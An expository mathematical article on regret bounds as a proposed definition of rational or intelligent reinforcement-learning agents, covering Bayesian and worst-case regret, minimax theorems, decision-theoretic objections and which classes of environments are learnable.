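# Regret bounds as a criterion of rationality for reinforcement-learning agents

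## What regret measures and why it is proposed as a test of rationality

A reinforcement-learning agent tries to collect as much reward as it can in an environment it does not know in advance. Its regret is the reward it could have expected had it known the environment from the start, minus the reward it can expect starting without that knowledge. Learning theorists use regret to grade algorithms. A regret bound is a theorem that an algorithm's regret stays below some limit in every environment of a stated kind.

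In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested that the right sort of regret bound could serve as a rigorous definition of intelligence, a condition that any agent would have to meet to count as acting well in a world it only partly knows. How good this definition is depends largely on which worlds the bound covers and what standard it compares the agent to.

### The setting

At each discrete time step, the agent chooses an action from a finite set and then receives an observation, also from a finite set. The history is the list of all actions and observations so far. A policy gives the probability of each possible next action, given the history. An environment gives the probability of each possible next observation, given the history and the latest action. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible course of events. The theory describes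 the agent only by its policy. A learning algorithm is a policy whose actions depend on the history in a useful way.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls this picture dualistic because the agent and environment are separate and interact only through actions and observations. The picture is accurate for a program that plays chess but less so for a robot, whose computer is part of the world it acts on.

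Each step also brings a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1, which depends on the history. Over an endless run of steps the plain sum of rewards can be infinite for good and bad policies alike, so the theory discounts: it picks a discount factor γ below 1 and gives each later step a smaller weight. The total reward is

$$U_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t .$$

The factor 1−γ makes the weights add up to 1, so the total also lies between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ sets how patient the agent is. Its effective horizon, the number of steps that matter to it, is roughly 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 this is 100 steps; the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the weight, and the first 459 carry 99%.

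The regret of a policy π in an environment μ is then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu,\gamma)=\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi'}[U_\gamma]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[U_\gamma],$$

where the expectation is over the histories that the policy and the environment produce together. The first term is the most that any policy can earn in μ, so regret is never negative. (That some policy does attain this maximum takes an argument, since there are infinitely many policies. It works because far-off steps carry so little weight that two policies which agree for long enough earn nearly the same.)

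### Three levers

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a primer for a newer theory in which hypotheses may leave part of the environment unspecified, gives the example of a bird facing three levers. Each pull either releases seeds, for a reward of 1, or does nothing, for a reward of 0. The first, second and third levers release seeds with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, whatever the bird did before.

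A bird that knew these numbers would always pull the first lever. Its expected reward would be 0.9 at every step, and because the weights add up to 1, its expected total reward would also be 0.9 at any discount factor. A bird that always pulls the third lever has an expected total of 0.3, so its regret is 0.6. A bird that picks a lever at random each time has an expected total of (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.3)/3, or about 0.57, so its regret is 1/3.

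Neither of these birds learns anything. A bird that learns must divide its pulls between finding out more about the levers (exploration) and pulling the one that looks best so far (exploitation), and it can do too much of either. Suppose it tries each lever once and then stays for good with one that paid, choosing at random if there is a tie. Quite often a worse lever pays on its single trial, and the regret of this policy settles near 0.19, however patient the bird is. Suppose instead that it pulls the lever with the best record two thirds of the time and a random lever otherwise. This bird finds out which lever is best but never stops wasting pulls, and its regret tends to 1/9 as γ approaches 1.

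A third bird pulls each lever 30 times and then commits to the one with the best record. The chance that the first lever does not come out ahead is below one in a thousand. In each round of three trial pulls, the bird gives up one expected payout compared with pulling the first lever three times (0.4 on the second lever and 0.6 on the third), so it gives up 30 over the whole trial phase. This adds about 0.2 to the bird's regret if its effective horizon is 100 steps, but only about 0.003 if it is 10,000 steps. How much exploration is worthwhile therefore depends on γ, which is why theorists usually consider a family of policies, one for each discount factor, and study what happens to their regret as γ approaches 1. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes the standard method for levers, which is to play the action with the best average so far and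 keep trying the others with a frequency that falls towards zero.

### What the agent treats as possible

Low regret in a single environment proves very little. The policy "always pull the first lever" has zero regret in the example, but it would have regret 0.6 if the mechanisms behind the first and third levers were swapped. The bird should be able to cope with either arrangement. The theory therefore gives the agent a hypothesis class, which is the set of environments it treats as possible. The policy's regret is then measured in all of them, either by averaging over the class or by taking the worst case. For the bird, the class might hold the six ways of assigning 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 to the levers, or every possible assignment of three probabilities.

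All of these environments are bandits, meaning that each outcome depends only on the current action. A Markov decision process, or MDP, also has a visible state, and the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In a small example adapted from the same primer, the state is the last lever pulled. Pulling a lever always gives a reward of 1, unless it was also the last lever pulled, in which case it gives the reward half the time. A bird that alternates between two levers gets 1 at every step, while a bird that sticks with one lever gets 1 on the first step and 0.5 on average at each later step, so the second bird's regret is 0.5γ. An agent in an MDP has to plan as well as find out which actions are best, which is all a bandit requires, because its current action affects the rewards it can get later.

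Many agents also have a prior, which gives each environment in the hypothesis class a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. As observations come in, the agent uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the environments that made those observations likely. A problem is realizable if the true environment belongs to the class, and non-realizable otherwise. A bird whose hypotheses are all bandits faces a non-realizable problem when it meets the alternating levers. Any agent in the physical world seems to face one too. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that this is because an agent cannot specify a hypothesis more complex to compute than the agent itself, and a world that contains the agent is more complex than the agent. Even so, most of the proved bounds concern realizable problems.

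### What expected utility theory leaves open

Philosophers and economists already have a formal account of rational choice, called expected utility theory. In this theory, a rational agent assigns probabilities to possible states of the world and values to outcomes, then chooses the action with the highest expected value. Theorems by von Neumann and Morgenstern and by Savage derive this rule from a short list of conditions on preferences. Savage's theorem also derives the probabilities, but does not require them to be accurate.

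That allows some odd cases. Suppose a bird is certain, before its first pull, that the second lever pays half the time and the other two never pay. Pulling the second lever forever then maximises its expected utility. Its beliefs are consistent, and it will never see evidence against them, because the second lever does pay half the time and the bird never touches the others. Its regret is 0.4 at every discount factor. The bird does not violate expected utility theory, which is about how to act on the beliefs one has. Regret addresses the separate question of which agents do well in a world they did not foresee.

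Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, likewise says that decision theory solves the problem of the rational agent when the true probability distribution of the environment is known. His own answer for the unknown case is AIXI, an idealised agent he introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI has a prior over all computable environments, borrowed from Ray Solomonoff's theory of sequence prediction. The prior favours simple environments. One whose shortest description as a computer program is $K$ bits long gets a weight proportional to $2^{-K}$, so ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of about a thousand. AIXI updates these weights on what it observes and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the updated weights, which makes it Bayes-optimal for this prior.

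No computer can run AIXI, and Hutter never presented it as something to build directly. It is still used as a reference point. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) treats it as a foundational model of powerful goal-driven agents, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places universal AI, the theory that grew out of AIXI, at the far end of the scale of machine intelligence. Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. But its construction guarantees only the best average result over its prior, and it can still do poorly in a particular environment.

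### The 2018 proposal

Kosoy's proposal starts from AIXI and several objections to it. Some computable environments contain traps, which are actions that irreversibly lose a substantial share of all future reward, and no agent can learn to avoid the traps in all such environments. AIXI also reasons as if nothing in the world could alter its own workings. It considers only computable hypotheses but is itself uncomputable, so it has no hypothesis for a world that contains another AIXI. It also seems to mishandle puzzles in which somebody predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction.

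Kosoy expected work on these problems to lead to an optimality condition in the form of a regret bound, which could then serve as a rigorous definition of intelligence. Informally, intelligence here is the ability to make choices that effectively promote one's goals in an environment that is not entirely known, and perhaps not entirely knowable. Regret is a natural measure of that effectiveness because it compares the agent with one that had nothing left to learn about the environment. Kosoy also thought the condition would help define what it means for an agent to have certain values. Roughly, an agent has those values if it is intelligent with respect to them, though this definition might have to be less strict.

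Kosoy aimed to find a regret bound strong and general enough to serve as a definition of rationality, and to settle what an agent should achieve before settling which algorithm achieves it. Kosoy did not claim that any bound known in 2018 was that definition. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's later account of the programme, broadens the aim to include any guarantee that holds in each environment separately rather than on average. It describes regret bounds as the most common guarantees of this kind in reinforcement learning. Critics doubt that such guarantees suit decisions with irreversible consequences.

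A regret bound, written out, is an inequality. For a hypothesis class $H$ and a family of policies $\pi_\gamma$ it has the form

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_\gamma,\mu,\gamma)\le f(\gamma)\quad\text{for every }\mu\in H,$$

with a function $f$ that, in the useful cases, goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Much of the content sits in $H$. If $H$ holds a single environment the bound is trivial, because the best policy for that environment meets it with $f = 0$. If $H$ holds every computable environment then, because of traps, no $f$ that goes to zero will do. A candidate for a definition of intelligence has to lie somewhere between.

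The function $f$ gives the rate at which regret goes to zero. A proof that regret goes to zero in every member of $H$ shows that the class is learnable, but without a rate it doesn't show how patient an agent must be for its regret to be small. If $f$ is the square root of 1−γ, an agent with an effective horizon of a million steps has regret of at most 0.001; if $f$ is the cube root, the limit is 0.01. Many papers, like Leike, don't use discounting and define regret as the total reward missed over $m$ steps. A total of order √m is then of order 1/√m per step, which corresponds roughly to the square root of 1−γ here.

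The first term in the definition of regret is a demanding benchmark because it assumes a policy that knows the environment fully from the first step. No policy matches it across even a modest class of environments. In the class of six lever arrangements, whichever lever the bird pulls first, that pull earns 1/3 less than the best lever would, on average over the six. The bird's regret is therefore no lower than (1−γ)/3 in at least one arrangement. A definition of acting well can't reasonably require zero regret, since that would mean knowing the environment in advance, but it can require regret to shrink as the horizon grows.

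A weaker benchmark is easier to meet, and sometimes much too easy. With the levers that give fewer seeds when pulled twice in a row, one could compare the bird only with birds that always pull the same lever. All three levers are equally good when used this way, so a bird that sticks to one would have no regret, even though it could collect nearly twice as many seeds by alternating between two.

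## Bayesian regret and worst-case regret

Averaging a policy's regret over the hypothesis class and taking the worst case both give the policy a single score, but the two scores can rank policies differently.

Write $\zeta(\mu)$ for the weight that a prior ζ gives to the environment μ in the class $H$. The Bayesian regret of a policy π is

$$\mathrm{BReg}(\pi,\zeta,\gamma)=\sum_{\mu\in H}\zeta(\mu)\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu,\gamma),$$

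and its worst-case regret is

$$\mathrm{WReg}(\pi,H,\gamma)=\sup_{\mu\in H}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu,\gamma),$$

where sup stands for the largest value, or for the limit from below if there is no largest.

Let $V^*_\gamma(\mu)$ be the highest expected total reward that any policy earns in μ. Bayesian regret then splits into two sums:

$$\mathrm{BReg}(\pi,\zeta,\gamma)=\sum_{\mu\in H}\zeta(\mu)V^*_\gamma(\mu)-\sum_{\mu\in H}\zeta(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu[U_\gamma].$$

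Only the last sum, the expected total reward under the prior, depends on the policy. The policy with the lowest Bayesian regret is therefore the one with the highest expected reward, which is the Bayes-optimal policy. An agent that already maximises expected reward would behave the same way if it minimised Bayesian regret instead, but a score of zero would now mean that its expected reward equals the benchmark's.

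Even the Bayes-optimal policy rarely achieves zero Bayesian regret. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, divide a policy's Bayesian regret into two parts. The first is the Bayesian regret of the Bayes-optimal policy, which results from not knowing the environment. The second is the policy's additional regret compared with the Bayes-optimal policy.

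Worst-case regret can't be split this way, because the benchmark varies between environments and the maximum is taken after subtracting the agent's reward from the benchmark. A single choice can show how the two notions differ. A safe action gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives 0.9 in a good environment and 0.1 in a bad one, and the agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

| Policy | Regret, good case | Regret, bad case | Worst-case regret | Bayesian regret with weight 0.9 on the good case |
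|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Risky | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Either, by a fair coin | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An agent that is 90% sure of the good case should take the risk, which gives it a Bayesian regret of only 0.04 but a worst-case regret of 0.4, the highest possible here. The coin flip halves the worst-case regret but makes the Bayesian regret five times as high. Under any prior, the coin flip's Bayesian regret is the average of the two plain actions' Bayesian regrets, so it can't be lower than both, and randomising helps only an agent that is concerned about the worst case.

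### The least favourable prior

Suppose an opponent chooses the prior to maximise the agent's Bayesian regret, given that the agent will respond with the Bayes-optimal policy. If the opponent puts weight $w$ on the good case, the safe action has Bayesian regret $0.4w$ and the risky one $0.4(1-w)$, and the agent takes the action with the smaller regret. The opponent does best with $w=1/2$, which gives a Bayesian regret of 0.2. Statisticians call such a prior least favourable.

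The same number, 0.2, was the lowest worst-case regret in the table. The minimax theorem for regret states that this is no accident:

$$\min_\pi\max_{\mu\in H}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu,\gamma)=\max_\zeta\min_\pi\mathrm{BReg}(\pi,\zeta,\gamma).$$

An average is never larger than the maximum, so for any prior the best achievable Bayesian regret is at most the best achievable worst-case regret. To prove that no algorithm has worst-case regret below some level, it is therefore enough to find one prior under which even the Bayes-optimal policy has Bayesian regret of at least that level.

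The other half holds only under certain conditions. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the equality for a finite set of MDPs with finitely many states and actions, a known reward function, a finite horizon and an agent that may randomise. A randomising policy amounts to a lottery over deterministic policies. Bayesian regret is therefore linear in both the lottery and the prior, so von Neumann's theorem on two-player zero-sum games applies. Without the coin flip, the equality fails in the example, because the best worst-case regret is 0.4 while the right-hand side stays at 0.2. Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that the equality generally fails for deterministic policies.

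For larger classes, *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) gives the rule of thumb that the equality holds whenever the conditions of Sion's minimax theorem do. Sion's theorem extends von Neumann's to infinite sets of strategies, given some compactness and continuity. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, need only a finite set of actions. Their setting includes problems where the agent sees a signal that may reveal little about its reward, and they compare the agent with the best single action, not the best policy. In their version, the maximum over priors becomes a supremum over priors that each cover finitely many cases, so there may be no least favourable prior, only a sequence of increasingly unfavourable ones. Their proof shows that a policy with the right worst-case regret exists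 but does not construct one. The theorem still lets them prove a bound under an arbitrary prior, where the analysis is easier, and apply it to the worst case. For bandits with $k$ actions and $n$ steps, they lower the proved upper bound on total regret from $\sqrt{8kn}$ to $\sqrt{2kn}$.

The theorem does not imply that every Bayes-optimal policy under the least favourable prior minimises worst-case regret. At $w=1/2$ all three policies in the table have Bayesian regret 0.2, so always taking the risk is Bayes-optimal, but its worst-case regret is 0.4. Kleine Buening and colleagues find the same pattern with small sets of MDPs, where at least two policies tie at the least favourable prior and a particular mixture of them has the lowest worst-case regret.

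For two levers and a discount factor of 0.9, they searched among Beta distributions (a standard family of priors for an unknown probability) and found a least favourable prior close to Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each lever. This prior is nearly uniform over the possible payout probabilities, with slightly more weight near 0 and 1. As the discount factor or the number of levers increased, the least favourable prior shifted its weight towards the middle. Because the implied prior changes with the discount factor, the minimax policies for different discount factors do not describe one agent with fixed opinions that grows more patient. In tests on sets of 16 MDPs, the minimax policy had clearly lower worst-case regret than the Bayes-optimal policy for a uniform prior.

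### From an average to every environment

The minimax theorem links Bayesian regret to worst-case regret through a specially chosen prior. A cruder link holds for any prior that gives every environment nonzero probability, and it matters more for Kosoy's proposal, which requires a guarantee in each environment.

Suppose $H$ is countable, meaning finite or listable as μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, and suppose the prior gives every member a positive weight. Every term in the sum that defines Bayesian regret is at least zero, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. Dividing by the weight gives

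$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\mu,\gamma)\le\frac{\mathrm{BReg}(\pi,\zeta,\gamma)}{\zeta(\mu)}.$$

If the Bayesian regret of a family of policies goes to zero as γ approaches 1, its regret in each environment also goes to zero, because $\zeta(\mu)$ stays fixed.

Conversely, if regret goes to zero in every member of $H$, so does the Bayesian regret. The weights add up to 1, so for any small ε > 0, some finite set of environments carries at least 1−ε of the weight. The other environments add at most ε to the Bayesian regret, since no regret exceeds 1. Once γ is close enough to 1, every regret in the finite set is below ε, and the Bayesian regret is below 2ε.

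So if the prior gives every environment positive weight, Bayesian regret vanishes exactly when regret vanishes in every environment. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that if any family of policies learns the class, the Bayes-optimal policies learn it too, since their Bayesian regret is at least as low. If the prior gives an environment zero weight, low Bayesian regret guarantees nothing about regret there, which is how the bird that was certain about its second lever could lose 0.4 at every discount factor.

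The inequality can't be improved in general, because its two sides are equal in the safe-or-risky choice. The Bayesian regret of 0.04 divided by the bad case's weight of 0.1 is 0.4, which is the agent's regret in the bad case.

The inequality gives no rate that is uniform across environments. Under a prior that favours simple environments, like AIXI's, an environment whose shortest description is 20 bits long has a weight of around one in a million. The inequality then guarantees a regret of at most 0.01 in that environment only if the Bayesian regret is at most around $10^{-8}$. If Bayesian regret falls like the square root of 1−γ, that requires an effective horizon of around $10^{16}$ steps, even though 20 bits is a very short program. The agent may well do better in practice than the inequality guarantees.

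For a finite class, worst-case regret is at most Bayesian regret divided by the smallest prior weight. For an infinite class, there may be no uniform guarantee. For example, suppose an agent can either take a wage of 0.5 or dig. In environment $n$, digging pays nothing the first $n$ times and 1 every time after that. In one further environment, digging never pays. An agent with an effective horizon of $h$ steps could dig for about $\sqrt h$ steps, then go back to the wage if it has found nothing. For any fixed $n$, the agent digs long enough to reach the reward once $h is large enough. If digging never pays, it wastes only about $\sqrt h$ of its $h$ steps. Its regret therefore goes to zero in every environment as $h$ grows.

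Its worst-case regret does not tend to zero, and neither does any other policy's. For each γ, we can choose $n$ so that $\gamma^n$ is about 2/3, which puts the reward roughly 0.4 of a horizon away. Under a prior that gives equal weight to this environment and the empty one, an agent that knew which environment it was in would earn 2/3 or 1/2, so 7/12 on average. An agent that doesn't know earns 1/2 on average whether it takes the wage or digs until it finds out, and no policy in between does better. The lowest possible Bayesian regret is therefore about 1/12, and by the easy half of the minimax theorem every policy's worst-case regret over the class is at least that, however patient the agent.

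A regret bound like the one given earlier, with one function $f(\gamma)$ for the whole class, thus requires more than regret going to zero in each member. It isn't obvious that a definition of rationality should require this. In the digging class, failure to meet the uniform bound seems to reflect a real difficulty in the world, since there is always some reward just far enough away that looking for it is a gamble.

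### Worst-case regret as a rule for choosing

Statisticians and economists have argued about worst-case regret since the 1950s, mostly as a rule for making a single decision without a prior. Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, proposed choosing the procedure whose worst expected loss is smallest. In terms of rewards, this means choosing the option with the highest worst-case reward, which is called the maximin rule. As Manski recounts in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Leonard Savage objected in 1951 that the rule is "ultra-pessimistic" and may leave a person acting as if ignorant after any amount of relevant experiment. This objection does not apply to minimizing worst-case regret.

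The safe-or-risky choice shows how much minimax regret and maximin can differ for a learning agent, if the agent faces the choice at every step in an unchanging environment and sees the reward from each action. Trying the risky action once reveals whether the agent is in the good case or the bad one. This adds no regret in the good case and 0.4(1−γ) in the bad one, so worst-case regret goes to zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1. A maximin agent never tries the risky action, because any chance of taking it would lower the agent's reward in the bad case below the 0.5 it can guarantee. Its regret in the good case is therefore 0.4 at every discount factor. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people still confuse the two rules, which agree only in special cases.

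Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, gives a statistical version due to Hodges and Lehmann. A person watches $n$ tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and then names a number $q$ as the probability of heads on the next toss. The fine is $(1-q)^2$ if the coin lands heads and $q^2$ if it lands tails. The fine for naming 1/2 is always 1/4, and any other number has a higher expected fine if the coin is fair. So a person who minimises the worst-case expected fine names 1/2 even after a thousand heads in a row. Regret subtracts the expected fine of someone who knows the true probability $p$ of heads, which leaves $(q-p)^2$. A person who minimises worst-case regret does use the tosses, and the worst-case regret falls to $1/(4(1+\sqrt n)^2)$, or about 0.002 after 100 tosses.

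The same problem shows a weakness of the minimax rule. After 100,000 tosses, giving the observed frequency of heads as the answer has a worst-case regret about 0.6% higher than the minimax answer. But the frequency has more regret only if the true probability is within 0.04 of 1/2. If the true probability is 0.8, the minimax answer has about 55% more regret. Savage took this as evidence that the rule is at best a rule of thumb, because hardly anyone is sure enough that a coin is nearly fair to prefer the minimax answer. By the 1972 edition, he counted minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of the statistics he had grown up with.

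(Savage also disliked the word "regret", since it suggests that the person finds out what they missed. Nothing in the definition requires that, and a reinforcement-learning agent usually never finds out either.)

Herman Chernoff raised the best-known objection in 1954. Suppose there are two possible states of the world and the agent must pick one option without randomising.

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Largest regret, choosing from a and b | Largest regret, choosing from a, b and c |
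|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| c | 1 | 0 | | 0.5 |

When the options are a and b, the agent picks a. When c is added, the agent switches to b, even though it does not pick c. The new option raises the benchmark in state 1 from 0.8 to 1, which increases the worst-case regret of a more than that of b. The switch violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that an option the agent passes over should not affect its choice among the rest. Savage compared it to telling a butcher that, since there is goose, one will have duck instead of chicken. Allowing randomisation removes this reversal, but the agent's choice between a and b still depends on whether c is available. Without c, the agent chooses a with probability 4/7 and b with probability 3/7. With c, it chooses a and c with probability 1/2 each and never chooses b.

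*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that the effect is general. Any option that is best in at least one scenario can become the minimax regret choice once someone adds a suitable extra option, so whoever chooses the list of options can steer the decision. However, Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, notes that Chernoff's whole argument is a few sentences reporting a feeling about what a reasonable criterion should do, and he denies that obeying the condition is a virtue in itself. His view has some merit, because an agent that wants to stay close to the best it could have achieved has a reason to care about c. With c on offer, choosing a means giving up 0.5 in state 1.

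Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, made the dispute more exact by asking which conditions on choice the rule satisfies. Because no single ranking of options fits the rule, his axioms concern what the agent selects from each menu. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) restates two of them. Under the first, mixing every option on the menu with the same alternative, in the same proportion, doesn't affect the choice. The second, a weakened form of Chernoff's condition, applies when no added option is strictly better in any state than every option already on the menu. Adding such options either leaves the choice among the old options unchanged or leads the agent to choose only new ones. In the example, c is strictly best in state 1, so the axiom permits the switch. Had c yielded 0.8 there, the benchmark would have stayed the same and the agent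 would have kept a.

Stoye also suggests treating violations of Chernoff's condition as the sign that an agent lacks a definite prior. This fits the algebra at the start of the section. Under a single prior, the benchmark drops out of the comparison, so options that the agent doesn't choose have no influence on it.

### Regret over time

A rule that depends on the menu has a further problem when the agent's actions shrink the menu. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, illustrate this with a student who has an exam in two days. With numbers that meet their conditions, studying on both days is worth 5 if the exam is hard and 0 if it is easy. Playing first and then studying is worth 2 either way. Playing on both days is worth 1 if the exam is hard and 4 if it is easy. The largest regrets for these plans are 4, 3 and 4 respectively, so the student plays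 on the first day and plans to study on the second.

When the second day comes, only two plans remain. If the student compares just these, studying has a largest regret of 2 and playing has 1, so she plays again. If she keeps the lost chance of two days' study in the comparison, the largest regrets are still 3 for studying and 4 for playing, and she studies as planned. Halpern and Leung prove that an agent which keeps such forgone options in the comparison never reverses its plans if it learns nothing new along the way. To avoid reversals when it does learn, the agent must still keep these options, and its beliefs must also meet a further condition. Roughly, if the agent combines one prior's probabilities for what it will observe with another prior's probabilities for what would follow, the result must also be in its set of priors. An agent with one prior meets this condition automatically.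 A Bayes-optimal agent that updates by Bayes' rule and recomputes its plan after each observation always finds the old plan still optimal.

Learning theorists measure regret against the best policy from the first step, so the comparison already includes options the agent has since given up. The agent's policy also specifies in advance what to do after every history, so an agent that chooses a minimax policy once and follows it doesn't reverse its plan. But the natural way to build a planner is to have it recompute its minimax policy as it goes, and such an agent can reverse its earlier plan.

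Chernoff's objection also loses much of its force against a regret bound, because many policies may meet the bound and an agent need not choose the one with the lowest worst-case regret. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between a, b and c, with the state fixed and the payoffs visible. If it tries c once, it learns the state, then keeps to c in state 1 or changes to a in state 2, and its regret is at most 0.5(1−γ). If c is unavailable, it can learn the state by trying b, with regret of at most 0.4(1−γ). In both cases it gets nearly the best available reward in each state, and the disagreement over whether to prefer a or b affects only a vanishing share of its reward. The reversal depended on every option doing badly in some state. That is still true for an impatient agent, or for one that cannot recover from its first mistake, so the objection stands in those cases.

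### Regret over a set of priors

Averaging with one prior and guarding against every environment are the two ends of a range. In between, an agent might have a set $P$ of priors that it considers reasonable and judge a policy by

$$\sup_{\zeta\in P}\mathrm{BReg}(\pi,\zeta,\gamma).$$

If $P$ contains a single prior, this is Bayesian regret. If it contains every prior, it is worst-case regret, because the set then includes priors that put all their weight on one environment. Vinayak Pathak made this observation in a discussion of Kosoy's later work and asked what theorists had proved about the intermediate cases. Decision theorists know the rule as minimax expected regret. (It differs from letting each hypothesis be a set of outcome distributions, which a later section covers.)

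In the safe-or-risky choice, suppose the agent says only that the probability of the good case is between 0.6 and 0.9. Taking the risk is then best for every prior in the set, and the largest Bayesian regret is 0.16, reached at 0.6. If the range widens to between 0.4 and 0.9, the agent does best by flipping a coin again, and the largest Bayesian regret is 0.2. This wider set contains the least favourable prior, and no set containing that prior gives the agent a better guarantee than worst-case regret does.

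Chernoff's problem also recurs in an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), in which a player believes that an opponent will make a particular move with a probability between 0.25 and 1. Three of her four options tie for the lowest regret, but if one of the three is removed, only one of the other two remains acceptable.

If an agent updates each prior in a set separately and treats them all as equally credible afterwards, evidence may never narrow the set. Halpern and Leung give the example of a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.25 and 0.75, with one prior for each value. A hundred tosses leave this set unchanged, because each prior assigns probability 1 to its own value. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), they propose giving each prior a weight and raising or lowering that weight according to how well the prior predicted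 the data.

A theorist who only evaluates whole policies from the first step does not need to update the priors in $P$, and for countable classes the earlier proof carries over with one extra condition. Suppose that for every ε there is a finite set of environments with weight at least 1−ε under every prior in $P$, and that each environment has positive weight under at least one of these priors. Then the largest Bayesian regret over $P$ goes to zero exactly when regret goes to zero in every environment. Any finite set of priors satisfies the condition on finite sets of environments. The set of all priors on the digging class does not, because however patient the agent becomes, some prior in the set gives its weight to environments where the reward is buried just too far away.

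## When a class of environments can be learned as the discount factor approaches one

A hypothesis class $H$ is learnable if some family of policies, one for each discount factor, has regret that goes to zero in every environment of the class as the discount factor approaches 1:

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_\gamma,\mu,\gamma)=0\quad\text{for every }\mu\in H.$$

The limit applies to each environment separately, so the digging class from the last section is learnable even though no single bound $f(\gamma)$ holds for the whole class.

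An agent that has to learn which environment it is in can't avoid some regret, because the early steps it uses to explore count toward its total reward. Suppose the best policy earns 1 at every step, and the agent earns nothing for the first 100 steps while it explores, then plays perfectly. Its regret is $1-\gamma^{100}$, the share of the total discount weight that falls on those 100 steps.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Regret from 100 exploratory steps |
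|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 1% |

At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight, so an agent that spends them exploring can't make up the reward it loses, however well it acts afterwards. Running it for longer doesn't help, because the steps after the 459th carry only 1% of the weight. The same period of exploration takes up a small share of the weight only when γ is closer to one, which is why learning theorists take the limit in γ.

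Each policy in the family can use its own discount factor to decide how long to explore. An agent with an effective horizon of $h$ steps might explore for $\sqrt h$ steps, which is 10 steps when $h$ is 100 and 1,000 steps when $h$ is a million. The longer exploration lets the more patient agent distinguish environments that differ only slightly, yet it takes up 0.1% of the horizon instead of 10%.

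### Which classes are learnable

A countable class of environments is learnable if every finite subset of it is, by a theorem in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. To see why, we can list the environments as μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, and for each $n$ we take a family of policies that learns the first $n$ of them. For a given γ, let $n(\gamma)$ be the largest $n$, up to the effective horizon, for which the $n$-th family has regret of at most $1/n$ in each of its $n$ environments. The combined agent uses that family's policy. For any fixed $N$, the $N$-th family meets this regret bound once γ is close enough to 1, so $n(\gamma)$ grows without limit. Any given environment is eventually among the first $n(\gamma)$, and from then on the combined agent's regret there is at most $1/n(\gamma)$, which goes to zero.

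In effect, the agent considers more possibilities as it becomes more patient. In the digging class, the added possibilities are longer delays before the reward.

The theorem fails for uncountable classes. Suppose an environment is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and the agent earns 1 each time it guesses the next digit. If the class is finite, the agent can guess the digit that comes next in most of the sequences that still fit. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of them, so with 1,000 sequences it makes at most nine mistakes. But if $H$ contains every infinite sequence, an agent facing a randomly chosen one guesses right half the time, whatever it does. Its regret averages 1/2 over the class at every discount factor, so its regret cannot go to zero in every sequence.

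If a countable class of environments can't be learned, it always has a finite subset that can't be learned either. That subset can have as few as two environments, for instance if one door leads to lasting reward and the other to lasting loss, and the doors are swapped between the two environments.

Bandits don't have this problem, and any countable class of them can be learned. By the theorem, it is enough to prove this for finite classes, where the standard method from the first section works. As γ approaches 1, the agent can try each action more and more times, so by the law of large numbers the average rewards converge to their true values, while the fraction of the horizon spent exploring goes to zero. The class doesn't even have to be countable, because the earlier bound of $\sqrt{2kn}$ holds uniformly for all bandits with $k$ actions.

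The same source states a broader theorem about partially observed Markov decision processes (POMDPs). In a POMDP, unlike in an MDP, the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. Any class of POMDPs is learnable if each has finitely many states and is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1. Roughly, no mistake made over a short period does much harm in the long run, because the agent can undo it.

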